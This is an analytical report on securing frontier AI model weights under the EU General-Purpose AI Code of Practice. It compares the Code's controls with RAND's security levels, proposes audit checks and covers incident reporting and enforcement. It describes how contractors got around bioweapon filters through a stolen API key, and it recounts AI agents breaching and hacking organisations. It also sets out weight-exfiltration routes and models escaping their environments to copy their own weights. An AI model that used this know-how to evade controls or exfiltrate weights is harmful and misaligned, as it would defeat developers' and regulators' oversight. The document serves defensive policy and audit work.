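In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. The company said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

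The outcome fits Anthropic's claim that it separates networks of different sensitivity. But the public accounts don't establish that the agents tried to cross from the business systems to the weights, so the outcome doesn't show that the separation would withstand an attack. The stolen information could also help a later attack. For example, internal messages may reveal who approves access to weights, which would make a phishing message to those people more convincing.

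A company's report that its weights were untouched is stronger evidence if its logs would reliably reveal access, but outsiders don't know how reliable those logs are. If an intruder like this had a 2% chance of reaching the weights, and the logs would reveal such access four times out of five, finding nothing in them would lower the chance to about 0.4%. If the logs would reveal it only one time in five, the chance would still be about 1.6%.

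In the other event, on 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to Ifeng. A recording device in a meeting room can't copy a weight file, so the case isn't evidence for or against OpenAI's encryption or access controls. If the accusation is true, someone who passed the company's screening was willing to spy on it, which is a reason to limit what any one employee can do.

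An incident from the spring of 2026 is more relevant to the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

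Nobody took any weights. The key let the contractors send questions and receive answers, which a hardened interface should allow even when the wrong person is using it. The failure was in authorisation, under point (1) of Appendix 4.3, and the first alarm did not come from Anthropic's own monitoring. Going by the public account, the contractors wanted to use the models, not steal them, so the incident shows little about how well the interface would resist an attempt to extract the weights.

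## How the Code's list compares with security engineering guidance

Guidance from security engineers is a more independent benchmark for the Code's list than developers' own documents. Under Measure 7.3, a signatory must explain in its Model Report how far its security matches relevant standards or guidance. The measure's only example of such guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published about a year before the Code.

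### How RAND built its five levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The team listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to armed break-ins, and divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method was for each class on a scale of 1 to 5.

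RAND used the scores to place each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it counters. Eight of the methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for states, so defences against them start at SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers of protection in case one fails.

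| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main controls on weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 128-bit encryption, access for relevant staff only, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storage on servers only, 256-bit encryption, keys in a key management system, hardware security keys for staff |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | A few central storage locations, dedicated machines, copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people |
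| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, isolated storage, output limits enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND expects security teams to adapt the lists, which it says are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

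### What SL3 adds

SL3 is the most relevant level for the Code because it is designed to stop much the same attackers that every Security Goal has to cover. It is much stricter than SL2, which allows a developer to have several untracked copies on its internal network as long as each gets the required protection. Under SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers can't make their own copies. Each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

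Even authorised staff can't simply read the weight files at SL3. RAND offers three ways for them to work with the weights:

- They use narrow functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse.
- They run any code they like on a server that limits total output, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- They work freely on an isolated network, in a room where security staff stop storage devices from entering or leaving.

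Certifying a function is hard because even one that returns a single weight can expose them all if a program calls it repeatedly. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives full access to the weights and so fails all three options.

RAND also limits the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 people may use the output-limited server, up to 50 may use the isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

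Output limits were just as contentious, and RAND's own figures for them are inconsistent. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of a 1 TB model, not 1%. RAND also advises developers to assume that a useful stolen copy is at least ten times smaller than the original, to allow for compression and partial theft. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 GB at most, which one account would need more than eight years to take out but 50 accounts could take out in two months. The quota would therefore stop a lone insider, but a developer would also need the limit on total output in case an attacker hijacked many accounts.

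### Work on SL5 since 2024

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The hardest problem was serving customers, since a model on a completely isolated network can't answer them. RAND recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules, with an interface designed for machine learning.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip suppliers and data centre operators, are collaborating on a technical roadmap and a standard for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues published the first revision of their SL5 standard, which includes the hardware limit on outbound data described earlier, in May 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach that level in the United States.

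RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) deals directly with serving customers. It proposes purpose-built data centres with strictly separated parts. Data diodes, hardware devices that let data through in only one direction, would control the traffic between them. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for exchanging data between the parts work as specified.

The Code's list is far from this level.

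### The ten points on RAND's scale

The table gives the RAND level with the closest match to each of the Code's ten points. The placements are approximate because RAND organises its controls differently.

| Point | Closest level | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) Register of stored copies | SL2 | The Code requires a record of every copy, but SL3 also limits where copies may be |
| 4.2 (2) No copying to unmanaged devices | SL2 | SL3 also stops staff from making extra copies on managed machines |
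| 4.2 (3) Encryption | SL2 | The Code specifies a TPM, and RAND a key management system |
| 4.2 (4) Decryption only into memory | SL2 | RAND bans loose weight files outside controlled storage, which is less specific |
| 4.2 (5) Confidential computing | SL4 | Both allow exceptions: "as appropriate" in the Code, "when available" in RAND's list |
| 4.2 (6) Physical access | SL2 or SL3 | RAND suggests hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for devices at SL3 |
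| 4.3 (1) Authorised access | SL2 | RAND requires hardware security keys, while the Code accepts other second factors |
| 4.3 (2) Review of interface software | SL2 or SL3 | SL3 requires review by a security team, while the Code accepts automated review alone |
| 4.3 (3) Hardened interfaces | SL3 | The Code gives no figure for an output limit |
| 4.3 (4) Few people with non-hardened access | SL3 | The Code gives no maximum, and RAND bans most such access |

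Confidential computing is the only SL4 control on the Code's list. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for weight security, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production. Now that major cloud companies offer it, a provider may find it easier to adopt than some SL3 controls, such as removing researchers' direct access to the weights.

The Code is more specific than RAND in a few places. It sets a six-month interval for checking authorisations and requires decryption only into non-persistent memory. Its 256-bit minimum applies to weights both in transit and in storage, while RAND sets the same minimum for stored weights at SL2.

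Naming the TPM is the most unusual of these choices. RAND mentions TPMs only at SL1, as an example of what a modern work device should contain. RAND's advice to use a key management system is closer to the earlier recommendation to combine hardware security modules with TPMs.

### Controls that the Code leaves out

Centralised storage is the first important control missing from the Code's list. A provider that stores copies in 40 locations can comply with point (1) of Appendix 4.2 by recording them, but SL3 would require it to close most of those locations. This would leave the security team fewer places to defend and inspect, even if the provider still needs many serving copies.

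The Code doesn't require two-person approval either. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and nobody can bypass the check by editing the files directly. Under the Code's list alone, a single engineer could change the program that loads the weights, subject only to an automated review.

The Code partly covers limits on outbound data, since point (3) of Appendix 4.3 gives output rate limiting as an example of hardening. But it doesn't require the provider to enforce the limit in hardware or count all routes together. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, warns that besides the main network, thieves may use covert channels or the management network, through which administrators operate the machines. A limit on the public interface would not stop theft by those routes.

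The Code's list doesn't include isolated networks, though RAND offers one as an option at SL3 and recommends isolating weight storage at SL4. This omission is easier to defend than the others because isolation slows research and a public service needs some connection. For a model that only a few researchers use, however, isolation may be the simplest way to meet the Security Goal.

The largest gap is in supply-chain controls. Appendix 4 does not require developers to vet suppliers. At SL1, RAND already calls for developers to check the reputation of important software. By SL3, it expects them to track all installed software, and any supplier whose staff or code could reach the weights must be as secure as the developer itself.

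RAND cites the December 2022 compromise of a component used by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, as an example of the danger. Confidential computing wouldn't stop a malicious library if the provider had included it in the approved software. Reviewing interface software might catch it, but only if the provider also reviewed third-party libraries.

RAND also requires two independent layers of security at SL3, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. The Code's measures often provide two layers in practice, since encryption supplements the access controls on storage. But the list doesn't require the layers to be independent, so a single administrator might control both.

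### How the RAND level disappeared from the text

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, relied on RAND much more heavily than the present Code does. It required security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" and listed most of the present controls as a minimum. Centralised storage and two-person approval were not on that list, but RAND's benchmark includes both, so the draft arguably required them too.

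The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), published in March, required at least the "RAND SL3 security goal" or its equivalent. The change from "benchmark" to "goal" let a provider choose its own controls if they stopped the same attackers, and the listed controls became "illustrative examples". The drafters said they were responding to complaints that the measures were too prescriptive.

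The final text reversed part of this change. Samwald and colleagues removed the SL3 requirement but made each control's objective binding. A provider can replace the measure listed for each objective.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND level | SL3 benchmark | At least the SL3 goal or equivalent | None required; the report is an example of guidance |
| Status of the controls | Minimum list | Illustrative examples | Binding objectives with replaceable measures |
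| Storage on dedicated devices | Required | Example | Removed |
| Key storage | TPM | TPM, or a stronger method that later becomes best practice | TPM, "as appropriate" |
| Confidential computing | Once available and practical | If feasible | As appropriate |
| Check of authorisations | Regular | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Review of interface software | By a security team | By a security team | By a security team, by automated tools or both |
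| Limit on people with non-hardened access | Required | Not listed | Required |

The Code's treatment of stronger attackers also changed. The second draft only encouraged providers that expected attacks by states to adopt SL4 security. The third draft required security in line with SL4 from any provider that reasonably foresaw attackers of that class. The final text covers such attackers only if the provider includes them in its Security Goal.

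The Code retains part of SL3, because the attackers named in the Security Goal closely match those in RAND's third class. It no longer includes the outside reference for how much security is needed to stop those attackers. The third draft used SL3 as its minimum, and an example framework by METR still does.

The drafters had good reasons to avoid making RAND's benchmark binding. RAND didn't write it as a legal standard, and its experts disagreed about the details of SL3. The third draft's "or equivalent" wording would have addressed much of both concerns, and keeping it alongside the binding objectives would have given the AI Office a clearer basis for telling a provider that its security was too weak.

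### Objections to the list

The most detailed industry objection came before the third draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argued that prescriptive measures would lock in practices that change quickly. It asked the drafters to rely where possible on technical standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53 for the details.

Standards save companies from following several slightly different lists, but the ones the Code names are general, and ISO 27001 has no specific requirements for model weights. IAPS recommends a new security standard for AI data centres, which suggests that the existing ones are not enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for gaps in how widely used standards address threats including capable states and sophisticated insiders.

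Most of the controls on the Code's list will also remain useful when today's chips are obsolete. These include keeping a register, encrypting files and removing unnecessary access.

The TPM is the main exception. Neither RAND nor the industry comment singles it out, but the difficulty of managing thousands of TPMs, described earlier, suggests that they suit laptops better than clusters. By naming the TPM, the Code also favours it over any later replacement.

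The provider can substitute another control, which limits the harm, but it has to justify even a better design as a departure from the list. The third draft had a clause accepting stronger methods as they became best practice. That clause would have avoided this problem, and the drafters should restore it in a future version.

Another complaint is that several objectives have no threshold. A provider could count either 1 GB or 1 TB a day as an output limit, and either 30 or 300 people as a limited number. RAND warns that without a shared way to relate measures to results, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. The second draft had numerical indicators, but these measured only whether controls covered every copy and interface, so a weak control could still score 100%.

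Fixed numbers would also cause problems, because a safe output limit would change with each model and each advance in compression. Even careful experts can easily choose figures that conflict, as RAND's quota shows. It would be better for each provider to set and test its own figures. At SL4, RAND recommends both automated and manual attempts to take the weights out, much as the SL5 standard does.

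RAND also discusses the choice between strict and flexible rules. A strict list may draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs. For example, a provider could keep a perfect register and store every key on a TPM but still let one administrator copy the weights. The Code partly guards against this because completing the list isn't enough if the result falls short of the Security Goal.

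Flexible rules have the opposite weakness, since an organisation can follow them and still be insecure. A provider might replace the automatic register with a spreadsheet that someone updates monthly, and claim that it still accounts for every copy. The Code requires the provider to justify the replacement, but this works only if someone with enough expertise reads the justification critically.

On balance, a list is worth having because it makes gaps easier to notice, and RAND points out that strong protection against one type of attack doesn't compensate for a gap elsewhere. The Code's combination of binding objectives and replaceable measures is sensible. The list's main weakness is that it omits some controls, especially two-person approval and supplier checks.

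### The level that the listed measures would reach

A provider that applied only the measures listed in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 would probably reach SL2 for its weight controls, with some of SL3 and one control from SL4. It would not reach SL3, because RAND requires all of that level's controls, including centralised storage, dedicated machines and approval by several people. The other parts of Appendix 4 would add some measures from higher levels, such as background checks, but not these three.

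A signatory's Security Goal has to cover insiders and a well-equipped criminal group, and RAND's experts thought that stopping such attackers takes SL3. A provider that implemented only the controls on the Code's list would therefore probably miss its own goal.

The placement could be wrong by about half a level in either direction. A provider that interpreted every flexible term leniently, relied on automated code review and set a loose output limit would have security only slightly above SL2. One that used confidential computing throughout, restricted direct access to a dozen people and set a tight limit on all outbound data might be as hard to steal from as an SL3 developer, even without implementing RAND's full list.

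It's also uncertain how well RAND's 2024 controls stop the attackers they were designed for. Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, so a small criminal group may now be able to do what once took a much larger one. If so, meeting the SL2 list today may give a provider less security than RAND intended, and even the full SL3 list might no longer stop the group that the Code describes.

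The comparison with current practice is even rougher. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, the first author of the SL5 standard, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, the listed controls are near most developers' existing level, while meeting the Security Goal would take more.

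## Showing compliance and judging it

A provider can use every listed measure and still fail to meet its Security Goal, so the AI Office has to judge whether the provider has met the goal as well as which measures it has used. The Office relies mostly on evidence that the provider supplies, starting with the Model Report.

### What the Model Report contains on security

Measure 7.3, point (3), requires the provider to describe its Security Goal and all its security mitigations, explain how the mitigations meet the goal, and justify every departure from a listed measure. These mitigations include those from the rest of Appendix 4 and any the provider has added to stop stronger attackers.

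The explanation is the hardest part to write well. It should start from each attacker named in the goal. For a dishonest storage engineer, it would list the controls the engineer would have to defeat and the test that showed each control working.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires providers to describe the limitations of their safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse requests, but has no matching requirement for security mitigations. Measure 7.2 covers security limitations indirectly. It requires the provider to justify why the model's risks are acceptable and to give details of its safety margin, which must allow for someone getting around the security controls. The provider must also name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, such as a practical attack on the algorithm that wraps its keys.

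The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime. The interim report doesn't have to describe security, so the Office may not read about a model's weight controls in detail until three weeks after launch, when the weights have existed for months. Until then, it may have only the provider's Safety and Security Framework, which can describe security at a high level.

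Providers must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, but not if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools are unchanged. A provider could therefore move its keys to another cloud company without triggering the six-monthly update. It would have to update the report only if the move materially undermined the case that the risks were acceptable.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the provider may remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. For example, a provider might tell the AI Office that its HSM service has two known gaps but tell the public only that it encrypts its weights.

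### A worked justification: keys in an HSM service

Suppose the provider from the earlier examples, with 2,000 servers, one master file and 40 retained checkpoints, keeps its wrapping keys in HSMs and uses TPMs only for attestation, as this report recommends for large fleets. It could justify departing from point (3) of Appendix 4.2 as follows.

The provider must prevent unauthorised access to weights in transit and at rest. A TPM helps by keeping the encryption key inside hardware and by withholding it from other machines and from unapproved software, and the alternative has to do both.

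**Alternative.** The HSMs hold a separate AES-256 wrapping key for each of the 41 versions and never release these wrapping keys. They unwrap a data key only for a listed server with a valid attestation, and the service sends the data key over a connection with 256-bit security. Any change to the release rules needs two people.

**Evidence.** The provider attaches the results of tests that could have failed:

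| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The service covers every copy | An inventory matches the data key of each of the 2,129 stored copies to one of the 41 wrapping keys |
| Wrapping keys can't leave the HSMs | An HSM administrator tries to export one and fails |
| A stolen file is useless | Testers take a file and its wrapped key to an outside machine, and the service refuses the request |
| An altered server gets no key | Testers start a server with a modified operating system, and the service refuses it |
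| One insider can't change the rules | A change by one administrator has no effect until a second person approves it |
| Servers request keys only for real work | The provider matches 90 days of key releases with its job records |

The last check will rarely match every release to a job. If it matches 2,988 of 3,000, the provider should list and explain the other 12, for instance as servers restarting after a crash. An assessor can check those explanations.

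TPMs commonly sign attestations with RSA-2048 or a 256-bit elliptic curve, neither of which provides 256-bit security. An attacker could use a forged attestation to obtain a data key, so on a strict reading the arrangement misses the 256-bit figure. The provider could reduce this risk by accepting requests only from its own network, giving each server a second, post-quantum credential, and setting a date for replacing the chips. As with keys on a TPM, an intruder who controls an approved server can still obtain the key.

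An assessor should reject the justification if the service records failed attestations but releases the key anyway, if an ordinary backup contains a copy of the wrapping keys, or if one administrator can both read the storage and change the key rules. A narrower ground for rejection, which is easier to miss, is that the tests may cover the servers that answer customers while the evaluation cluster still reads its key from a configuration file.

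The provider has to show that its own arrangement achieves the objective. A certificate for the HSM isn't enough, because it shows that the device resists tampering in an approved configuration, but not who may request keys from it. Stating that HSMs are standard in the industry isn't enough either.

The Code doesn't set a standard of proof. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) criticises it for letting providers decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. For weight security, the AI Office could reduce that discretion by expecting a test result for each claim, as in the table above.

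### An assessor's checklist for the ten points

The assessor may be an internal auditor, an outside reviewer or an expert working for the AI Office. Measure 8.1 requires someone to give the provider's board, or a similar body, assurance that the provider's risk controls are adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning such responsibilities. Checking the weight controls requires more technical evidence.

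| Point | Evidence that the control works | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) Register | Ten weight files found on disk all have correct entries | Someone made most of the entries in the week before the audit |
| 4.2 (2) Unmanaged devices | The system blocks a test copy to an unenrolled laptop and alerts a named person | Alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads |
| 4.2 (3) Encryption | A file copied straight from a disk won't open without the key service | The policy specifies AES-256, but a script beside the file contains the key |
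| 4.2 (4) Decryption into memory | A recent leak test finds the deliberately planted piece and nothing else | The last test predates the current serving software |
| 4.2 (5) Confidential computing | The key service refuses a server in debug mode | Servers produce attestations, but no program checks them |
| 4.2 (6) Physical access | Door records, repair tickets and server outages agree | An inspector signed a form on a day when their badge opened no doors |
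| 4.3 (1) Authorised access | The last two reviews removed people, and a former employee's account fails | A manager approved 120 names in two minutes |
| 4.3 (2) Interface review | Reviewers catch most planted flaws, and each recent change has a review record | Changes go live despite unresolved warnings |
| 4.3 (3) Hardened interfaces | A test transfer of random data stops at the stated limit | The limit is higher than the connection's capacity |
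| 4.3 (4) Few people with direct access | The assessor's own count from permission data matches the provider's | The provider counted only direct permissions |

To test the register, an assessor needs to search for the files first and then check that each is registered, because working from the register to the files will never reveal an unregistered copy.

A random sample of ten files is enough to reveal a badly kept register, but not to confirm a well-kept one. If 5% of files are missing from the register, a sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The assessor would need to sample 59 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

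The assessor should also take most of the sampled files from research storage, evaluation machines and old drives, where forgotten copies are more likely. In the running example, 2,000 of the 2,129 copies are on identical servers, so a random sample of ten has a better than even chance of missing every checkpoint and master file.

For several controls, a log with no refusals is little evidence that the control works, because the log would look the same if nobody had tried a forbidden action or if the control had been off. The assessor should try an action that the control is meant to refuse and check that the log records the refusal. The staff who respond to alerts should not be warned about the test, but senior managers need to know about it so that nobody reports it to the police.

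The red-teaming and security reviews under Appendix 4.5 will already have produced some of this evidence. The Model Report must include any available reports from independent security reviewers, subject to confidentiality. But the Code calls for outside reviews only where the provider's internal expertise is inadequate, so a provider confident in its own staff may have no such reports. In that case, the AI Office should ask for more test results.

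Under Measure 10.1, providers must keep track of their measures and key decisions and give the AI Office the evidence on request. They must also keep certain documents for at least ten years after a model's launch, including a detailed description of its safety mitigations. That list does not include security mitigations, and the Code gives no retention period for the other evidence. A provider that deleted its key-release logs after a month would have little to show an assessor.

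### Reporting a theft within five days

Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has five days to send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. These are presumably calendar days, since the Code uses "business days" elsewhere.

The glossary's definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from their secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or the model itself. Opening a weight file therefore counts as exfiltration even if the intruder fails to get the file out. A blocked attempt to open the file would normally be a near miss, which may require an update to the Model Report but not a five-day report.

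The clock starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A provider might want to wait for its investigators to confirm the theft, but the duty to report likely thefts would mean little if the clock waited for proof. Suppose an alert on 1 March looks like a fault until 4 March, when logs show an unknown account reading every part of a model. The timetable would then be:

1. The first report is due by 9 March. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material on its involvement, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities.
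2. While the incident remains unresolved, updates follow at least every four weeks, so the first is due by 6 April if the provider reports on the last permitted day.
3. If the provider resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. It adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring.

The provider may say in a report that it doesn't yet have some of this information. It must keep its incident records for at least five years.

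The first report depends on records that the provider made before it suspected anything. According to the Code's recitals, such information is often lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. If a thief takes 1 TB over 90 days and the provider keeps logs for only 30 days, the provider can see just the last third of the theft and can't tell when it began.

At a minimum, the provider needs the register's history and records of file reads, key releases, and outbound traffic by machine and destination. These take up little storage. If each of 2,000 servers writes a 200-byte traffic record every minute, a year of traffic records takes up about 210 GB, a fifth of the size of one copy of the model. The provider should store all these records where an intruder who controls the servers can't edit them.

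A company with poor monitoring will learn of a theft later, if at all, and so have to report it later. The reporting deadline is therefore effective only when combined with the detection controls.

A provider could also argue that the theft of weights is not a serious incident under the AI Act if it has not yet hurt anyone. The Act defines a serious incident by harm such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and doesn't name weight theft. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. The argument is weak for a signatory, because the Code expressly names exfiltration, but stronger for a company that hasn't signed. Similarly, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future attacks by AI agents may not be.

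### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. The power to demand documents is probably the most useful for weight security, because testing how a model behaves reveals little about who holds its keys.

The AI Office first used that power on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty.

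Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on 26 August. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, and whether they protect their models' physical infrastructure well. It also asked about outside evaluators' access and about monitoring after launch. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

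If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. As Stan reports, refusing to provide information is punishable in itself, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the weights were insecure. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These are strong sanctions, but they would not by themselves make weights safer, because a withdrawn model's files stay on the provider's disks and still need protection.

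In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews reporting in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This is directly relevant to weight security because a model that can escape its environment may be able to copy its own weights out.

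According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because the Act exempts research. This is a version of the earlier dispute over models kept in-house.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. This coverage runs to 2 December and mentions no fine or formal finding about weight security. Four months is a short time for such a case, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. An expert would need several days to judge the HSM justification above, and each provider may depart from several listed measures.

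### How much the public should be able to check

A complete Model Report is valuable to a thief because it describes a company's defences and, if the company is candid, their gaps. The AI Office holds such reports from several developers, so one breach there could help attackers against all of them. The Act requires the Office to keep the reports confidential, and providers can submit them through a secure channel, but neither measure rules out a leak. Providers that fear a leak may write vaguely, which would make the reports less useful to the regulator.

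As with developers' public documents, naming the cipher would help a thief little, while details of an unpatched flaw would help much more. The provider can describe the control and the test result in the Model Report and keep the raw logs and network plans on its premises, where the AI Office's experts can read them. This fits Measure 10.1, which lets providers compile supporting evidence on request, but they still may not leave a known gap out of the report.

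Short public summaries give customers, researchers and journalists too little detail to tell whether a control has been tested or only described, or to compare companies easily. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods and reporting formats. Security summaries have the same problem, and fewer security results are published.

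Outside assessors could reduce both problems, because they can see the evidence inside the company and publish a conclusion without the details. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena, and the European AI Office has arranged a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. Such teams could check weight security too, if they included security engineers and the developer couldn't veto their findings.

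The AI Office should get the details despite the risk of a leak, because nobody else can compel a provider to supply them. The public only needs to know, for each of the ten points, whether the provider uses the listed measure or an alternative, who tested it and when, and whether it passed. A published failure might attract thieves, so the assessor could give the provider 90 days to fix the fault before publishing the result, much as security researchers do with software flaws.
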